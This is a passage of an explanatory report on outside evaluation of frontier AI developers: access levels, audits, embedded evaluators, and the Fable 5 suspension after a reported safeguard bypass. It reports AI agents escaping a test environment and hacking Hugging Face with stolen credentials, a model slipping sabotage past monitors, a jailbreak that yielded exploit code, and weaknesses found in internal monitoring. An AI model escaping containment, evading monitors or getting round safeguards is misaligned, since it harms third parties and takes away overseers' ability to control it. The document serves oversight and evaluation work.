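In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell matched evaluation methods to the access they require. Ordinary red-teaming needs only a black box, while tracing how a model reaches an answer needs at least some of its internals. Charnock and colleagues built on such distinctions in January 2026 with three access levels:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards. It might suit a minor update.
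- **AL2** adds limited access to internals, further training of the model, and details such as how well each filter performs. It might suit a large jump in ability.
- **AL3** gives full access to internals and comprehensive information, including records of the developer's own red-teaming. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate requirement. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, most evaluations should get at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can find obvious faults but can rarely design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. But over 20 business days, the developer may change the model so much that the result no longer applies to the released version.

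Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit of a well-protected public product can be correct and still mislead if staff use a riskier version internally or if the weights are easy to steal. Their proposal, also from January 2026, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

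| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, with classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring faults in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
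| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
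| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

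At AAL-1, the evaluator who found no failure in 300 tries could report that result for the version the company supplied. At AAL-2, the evaluator would also check that this version matched the one on sale, for example by comparing statistical patterns in their outputs. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to state the model version and safety configuration each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when either changes materially. This rule would cover the replaced classifier if replacing it counts as a material change, but the field has not agreed on which changes are material.

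Support for deeper access is less independent than it may appear from the number of papers. Casper is an author of the 2024 paper and both 2026 proposals, and several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluators that would benefit from such access. These ties do not make the arguments wrong, and developers have their own reasons to resist deeper access.

### Theft of secrets

A model's weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and each outside evaluator with access to them gives thieves another person or computer to target. Even partial access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who recovered details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

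Secure remote access keeps the weights on the developer's servers while evaluators run tests through a controlled interface. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, evaluators develop tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. Hardware can also isolate the computation so the evaluator does not see the weights and the developer does not see the test questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

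Even if the weights stay on the server, an evaluator could reconstruct them from some internal measurements. The interface therefore has to block certain requests, and a developer could use this as an excuse to block an awkward test. Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes over blocked requests.

On-site work allows evaluators to use a wider range of methods under supervision. One precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work in principle but considered it unfeasible in 2025. It also relies on evaluators keeping secrets after they leave. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks, since developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors. The comparison is fair, but evaluators would add to the risk from employees.

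### Help to attackers

The information that makes an evaluation useful would also help someone attack the product. A file of filter thresholds, known gaps and successful jailbreaks would save an attacker months of work. A dishonest evaluator with access to a model without refusal training could use it to assist with a cyberattack directly, without leaking the file. Honest evaluators can also cause harm by accident, as AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 showed.

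Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires, through temporary accounts that record what they do. Developers can also redact sensitive details that the conclusions do not depend on. For example, a report could omit the wording of a jailbreak but keep its success rate, the configuration it worked on and whether monitoring detected it.

Limited redaction works only if the developer does not use it to hide bad results. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. If a company refused access without an adequate reason, auditors would count the refusal against it. This puts pressure on the company but does not supply the missing evidence. The test itself also needs controls, because none of these measures would contain a model that escapes a badly isolated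 test.

### Customer privacy

Misuse records contain conversations with real people, who may have discussed an illness, a legal dispute or an unreleased product. Customers who accept a developer's safety monitoring have not necessarily agreed to let outsiders read their conversations. Removing names may not protect their privacy, since the content can identify them. They would bear the consequences of a leak but have no part in negotiations between the developer and the evaluator.

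An evaluator can often work with totals, such as the number of flagged accounts that staff reviewed within a day. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material that is too sensitive to share, or that a few auditors could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Tlaie and Farrell mention differential privacy, which makes it hard to infer anything about one person by adding random noise to results.

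These methods protect privacy partly by removing detail that evaluators may need. Noise that hides one person can also hide a single serious case of misuse. Summaries may contain errors, and if the developer produces them, the evaluator is again relying on the developer's account. Totals of flagged conversations also leave out any misuse that monitoring missed. Estimating how much was missed requires examining a sample of unflagged conversations, most of them from innocent customers. Evaluators can avoid some of this by sending harmful requests from their own accounts and checking how monitoring handles them, but this tests only the kinds of misuse they think of.

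### Adopting the developer's assumptions

Evaluators who read a developer's documents and talk to its staff every week may begin to think about risk as the developer does. They may test for the dangers the company has listed and accept its reasons for ignoring others. Attackers don't share these assumptions, and one who knows nothing about the design may try something that everyone inside the company has dismissed as impossible. Evaluators may also fear losing future work if they write a harsh report, even if their payment does not depend on the result.

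Using several evaluators can reduce this danger. One team could attack the product before reading anything about its design, while another used the documents to look for weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods, encourage them to register their questions and criteria before seeing results, and prevent developers from observing or influencing the tests. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

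Even several evaluators may share the same blind spots, because the field is small and many of its experts own shares in the companies they would assess. Teams that use the same methods can also miss the same faults, as similar classifiers do. Hiring more evaluators gives more people access to model internals, attack records and customer data, which makes leaks more likely.

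## What have evaluators inside AI companies been allowed to see?

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In 2026 some developers also let outsiders examine their internal systems, in several cases while working inside the company. The terms of access varied widely, even between evaluators at the same company.

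### Why evaluators want to be inside

A model can do damage before its developer releases it, and a test of the finished product comes too late to prevent that. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

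Many of the safeguards against such accidents are procedures, not properties of the model. OpenAI's internal monitor alerts staff when an agent misbehaves, but this helps only if someone reads the alert in time and has the authority to stop the work. An evaluator who sends requests to the model from outside can't learn whether that happens. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

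Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions), argues for letting outsiders assess training runs. A developer may have good evidence that a training run did not teach a model to scheme, but publishing that evidence would reveal commercial secrets. An outsider can review the evidence and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible.

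Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But it argues that understanding scheming takes different skills from building models, and that these skills do little to distinguish one company's product from another's. Outside evaluators can bring the specialists together in one team that works with several developers. This works only if such assessments become normal, because one cooperative developer would not support such a team for long.

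The argument about credibility is the better of the two. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ researchers on this problem, so they have at least some of the skills, but their staff cannot vouch for them as an outsider can. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, since it offers to do the work.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that models' ability to recognise tests is another reason to give evaluators deeper access. Records of what training rewarded do not depend on how the model behaves in a test, though someone still has to work out what the model learned from those rewards.

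### The first exercises

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and METR also sent the companies a questionnaire. A questionnaire can cover four companies in a month, but the answers show how a company believes its procedures work. Testing those procedures requires someone who can attack them.

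One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. METR reported in March that the employee had found several new vulnerabilities.

A similar pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. Soni and Mehraj report in Reuters that the two could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

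The researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so their findings may not describe the present system. Still, at both companies one or two outsiders found faults within three weeks that the developer had not known about. A lack of reported faults in a similar system elsewhere is therefore not a good reason to assume that it is sound.

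Time also limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More access would not have solved this without more people or more days.

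### What the companies promised and what the evaluators asked for

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in an essay to embed outside evaluators in his company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. Altman promised "employee-like access", and critics have quoted the phrase back at the company ever since.

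Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
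3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak freely to the company's board, and the company can redact their reports only to protect a few critical interests, through a process with a time limit.
4. The company does not retaliate for unflattering results, and evaluators have reason to expect that their funding would survive such results.
5. Evaluators get the access of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

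The signatories want such terms to become standard and enforceable. They cite AEF-1, an existing standard for the terms of outside evaluations, as an example, and link to early uses of it by METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Employees of all three organisations signed the letter in a personal capacity, so some signatories were proposing terms for work that their own organisations do. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed as academics.

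### What Anthropic opened

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Faculty, a specialist AI business within the consulting firm Accenture, is to attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic said many details were still open, so the announcement described a plan more than a working arrangement. The partnership is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the company as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

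The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much more definite. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture, or internal design.

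Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October, though Anthropic was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

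Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The day-to-day work is similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

The exception for architecture goes beyond what the open letter allows. Anthropic justifies it by saying that such details have a high risk of leaking. But the exception may matter more than it seems, because a model's architecture affects how well people can monitor it. Researchers at OpenAI had raised concerns internally about new architectures that could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture may find it hard to judge whether the next model's chain of thought will be as readable as the current one's.

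### What OpenAI opened

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive stored versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk with the researchers responsible. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety.

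Apollo's assignment is the largest of those with a published length, with six people due to work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 17 times the labour of the summer pilot. They will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes from the announcement: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

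The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its reasoning, finding no attempts in the internal records would be much less reassuring. The fourth claim can't be taken for granted, because OpenAI has already reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes got sabotage past its internal monitors when instructed to evade them.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the model learns from rewards for its results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, test versions of the model saved during training, and read records of the model's attempts and the monitor's warnings. Tests of a finished model don't cover this stage. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement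 about its scope.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to expert help than to a check on the company, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

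| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | People and time | Access to systems and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Risks from agents in internal use | One-month assessment window | Most capable internal models; questionnaire | Full report, with a statement about redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal monitoring | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Broad summary only |
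| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Comparable to an employee's | No settled rules when announced |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could subvert safeguards unnoticed | Six people, four months | Selected models and records; approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
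| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | First of two planned assessments | Saved models, training and monitoring records | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, tests and researchers | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Continuing collaboration | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI; some findings public |

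OpenAI does well on the second of the letter's conditions, since it has chosen four organisations with different specialities. It does poorly on the fifth. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, has defended the access, saying it is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. That may be true of each assignment, but an employee who notices a problem outside their own project can start asking about it, and an assessor with a fixed scope cannot easily do that.

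thezvi adds that none of the four assignments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic gives this as a main purpose of embedding evaluators, and METR's remit there includes safety practices.

OpenAI replied to such criticism that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The first point is largely fair, since Anthropic had written in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. But Altman had promised employee-level access, and the November agreements do not meet that standard. The second assessments planned by METR and Transluce will give an early indication of whether access deepens.

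### Talking to staff

Documents describe how a safeguard should work, but employees also know how it works when things go wrong. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging tool.

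Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if the system's records show the gap. If they do not, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

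Such a rule has a sensible reason behind it, since one employee can be mistaken and a published error would be hard to correct. The approval list is harder to defend, because if an employee who is not on it has something awkward to report, the company will learn of the contact before the conversation has properly begun.

Employees had a recent reason to be nervous about this. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

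The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team had suspected the three of leaking information about the company's model designs to an outside safety researcher. In September the team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public.

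The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

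The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not specified what information it believes the researchers shared, and disappearing messages are consistent with either account, since people use them both to hide leaks and as an ordinary precaution. Both accounts may also be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform outside investigators can exceed a limit that the company never clearly defined, and may then disagree with managers about whether this was a breach of trust or part of the job.

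The uncertainty itself harms embedded evaluation, because an employee who does not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. The letter's fourth condition would not help, because it protects evaluators from retaliation but not the staff who talk to them. OpenAI insists it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

The three had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept METR as one of the four assessors but gave it less than it had asked for. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

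### The right to publish

Companies have given evaluators different rights over the final text of what they publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of its post on a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, METR let Anthropic review and edit its summary of an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). METR conducted both evaluations from outside the companies, before the models were released.

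After the summer pilot at OpenAI, the company received the full 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether it omits an important finding.

In its survey of four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can use such a statement to judge how far to rely on the rest of the report, and it reveals no secrets. Evaluators can include one only if they have permission to comment on the redactions.

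METR has that permission in its October arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories that the two defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. A company that removed an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret would risk a public complaint from its own evaluator.

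Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall between those of the pilot and the Anthropic arrangement. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It will also list the questions it could not assess, which is useful because OpenAI can withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce's terms are stricter in one respect, since it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Tests before release do not reach these models, so the public would learn least about them.

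METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had been reviewing the company's risk reports since 2025, well before its staff worked on site, so these reviews don't by themselves show what the deeper access adds.

### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It regards this arrangement as temporary and wants the money to come eventually from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity.

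The open letter allows a company to pay its evaluator only if the payment doesn't depend on the findings and the two have no other significant business together. Accenture plainly does have other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, training on Claude for about 30,000 of Accenture's staff, and a centre in which both would invest. Accenture may well keep its evaluators apart from its sales staff, but the evaluators would still know, without any threat from Anthropic, that a harsh public report on Claude would damage a product the rest of the firm is helping to sell.

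METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. This makes it much easier for METR to refuse bad terms or walk away from an assignment. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donations cannot easily fund permanent teams inside every large developer, which may be why Anthropic looks to pooled or public money.

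thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the letter's first condition covers ownership as well as payment, and if OpenAI made another offer, Goodfire might have to consider it while writing a report on OpenAI.

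## What happens after an outsider finds a weakness?

After an outsider reports a weakness, the developer usually decides how serious it is and what to do about it. In June 2026, however, the US government acted first, and one reported bypass led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for all its users three days after releasing it. Most findings have less visible consequences.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

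Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called Trump administration officials about a way around the model's safeguards. The next day the government issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

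| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners | Anthropic |
| 11 June, night | Amazon calls officials; at least five other companies call then or the next morning | Unnamed sources, to Axios |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic, to Axios |
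| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export-control order arrives | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, with a new classifier | Anthropic |

### What each side has said

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirmed that the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. People disagree about how much this mattered.

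Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models could provide the same help. In its tests, many models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The other models needed no bypass to find the flaws, so an attacker had easier ways to get this help.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. Her reading is useful because she works for neither side, although Anthropic gave her the report.

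Anthropic's account changed in one respect. On 12 June the company mentioned only that a few minor, previously known flaws had been identified. It first mentioned the exploit code in its post of 30 June. In a later list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, Anthropic includes exploit development among the high-risk uses, yet it describes what Amazon obtained as routine defensive work. That description may be fair, since defenders do write such code to confirm that a flaw is real. Even so, the classifiers seem to have missed something Anthropic meant them to stop.

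The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. Anthropic says the letter containing the order gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. One official told Axios that other models are not national security threats because they do not surpass the bar that Mythos set. This suggests that officials worried less about what Amazon had extracted than about what else the same safeguards were blocking. It would also explain why the comparison with Haiku did not resolve their concerns.

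A person familiar with the government's thinking gave another reason, that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official described hours of talks early on Friday 12 June in which the administration tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were vague.

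Amazon has said the least. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks, and that Amazon does not share the details. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* found it unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, and cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked for feedback. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it would be odd for it to want to damage the company.

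CAISI, the government's own testing centre, could provide the most informative evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If this is right, testers in the Commerce Department thought well of the old safeguards, whose failure had led the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to order the suspension. But this is weak evidence, because Anthropic is a party to the dispute and is paraphrasing CAISI's view without giving any of its results.

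### Judging one bypass against the whole system

The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding does not contradict this, because a technique that works on one kind of request is much easier to find than one that works on most kinds. Anthropic said at launch that it expected narrow bypasses. An outsider who hears of a bypass has to work out whether it is narrow.

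When a layered product gives a harmful answer, every layer that acts before the answer has failed at least once, but one answer gives little information about how often they would fail again. In the earlier example of a hypothetical chatbot, the input check, refusal training and output check miss 10%, 20% and 30% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, 0.6% of harmful requests get through. Suppose a tester reports a trick that has produced one harmful answer. The tester can't tell from that answer alone which layers the trick defeats. If it defeats only the input check, requests that use it get through 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, of the time. If it also defeats the output check, they get through 20% of the time, and if it defeats all three layers, they always get through.

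If each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of account closure, an attacker without the trick has an 11% chance of succeeding before losing the account. The chance rises to 56% if the trick defeats the input check and to 83% if it defeats both checks.

To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs the success rate over many attempts, records of which layers failed, and evidence of whether monitoring detected the attempts. The outsider also needs to know how much the answers would help an attacker, which depends on what other tools can produce and whether the trick still works on harder tasks.

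For Fable 5, Anthropic published a clear answer only about the other tools. It gave no success rate for the technique against the original safeguards in either of its two posts on the suspension. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic also defended the product by pointing to its other layers, especially the monitoring meant to detect and shut down successful attacks. But the refusals and classifiers had already failed when Fable 5 answered Amazon's researchers, leaving monitoring as the main remaining protection. Anthropic did not report in either post whether the monitoring detected the researchers.

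The comparison with weaker models is also incomplete because, by Anthropic's account, the flaws in the demonstration were simple and already known. The comparison doesn't show what Fable 5 would do if someone used the technique on software with difficult, undiscovered flaws, where Anthropic considers the underlying model better than any other. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. An outsider could check this by trying the technique on harder targets and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5, which lacks these safeguards.

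Anthropic's new classifier stops the reported technique but interrupts harmless coding more often, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the repair added little safety and made the product worse for programmers. The repair may still have been worthwhile for Anthropic because it needed to get the model back on sale, so a visible repair is weak evidence that the weakness was dangerous.

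### A draft severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that developers have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
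| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

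Capability gain, which concerns skill in hacking, is easy to confuse with ease of weaponisation, which concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces work that impresses expert hackers, but needs an expert prompter, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and the rating is CJS-0.

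In all other cases, an assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it, for example that the weakness will take a long time to fix, or that it becomes considerably worse when combined with other known weaknesses. The second reason would cover a case like CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, where two software flaws seemed useless until the testers combined them with another technique.

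Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. If somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell, the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The capability gain is zero because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it. The same jailbreak would have been more severe in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference in severity comes from the other tools available at the time.

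The 2021 case also shows why assessors need the power to raise a rating. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, which lowers the total, even though the flaw affected software worldwide. Anthropic therefore lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score zero or close to it for capability gain. A zero would make it CJS-0, and the dispute over how easily others could repeat it would not affect the rating. The rating therefore depends heavily on capability gain and on how thoroughly someone tests for it. If the person who reports a jailbreak has tried it only on easy targets, weaker models will match the results and the rating will be low, even if the technique could do much more. The draft would be safer if it required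 the assessor to try harder targets before recording a zero.

Because a jailbreak is rated against what freely available models can already do, the same jailbreak gets a lower rating as those models improve. This is reasonable for deciding which current findings to fix first, but a lower rating does not mean that the help has become harmless, since it may only reflect that attackers can now get that help in more places.

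The scale covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic plans to use it to adjust its response to new findings, and has promised to start working on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It has also opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, and is setting up a team to monitor the reporting channels around the clock.

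### A developer grading findings about itself

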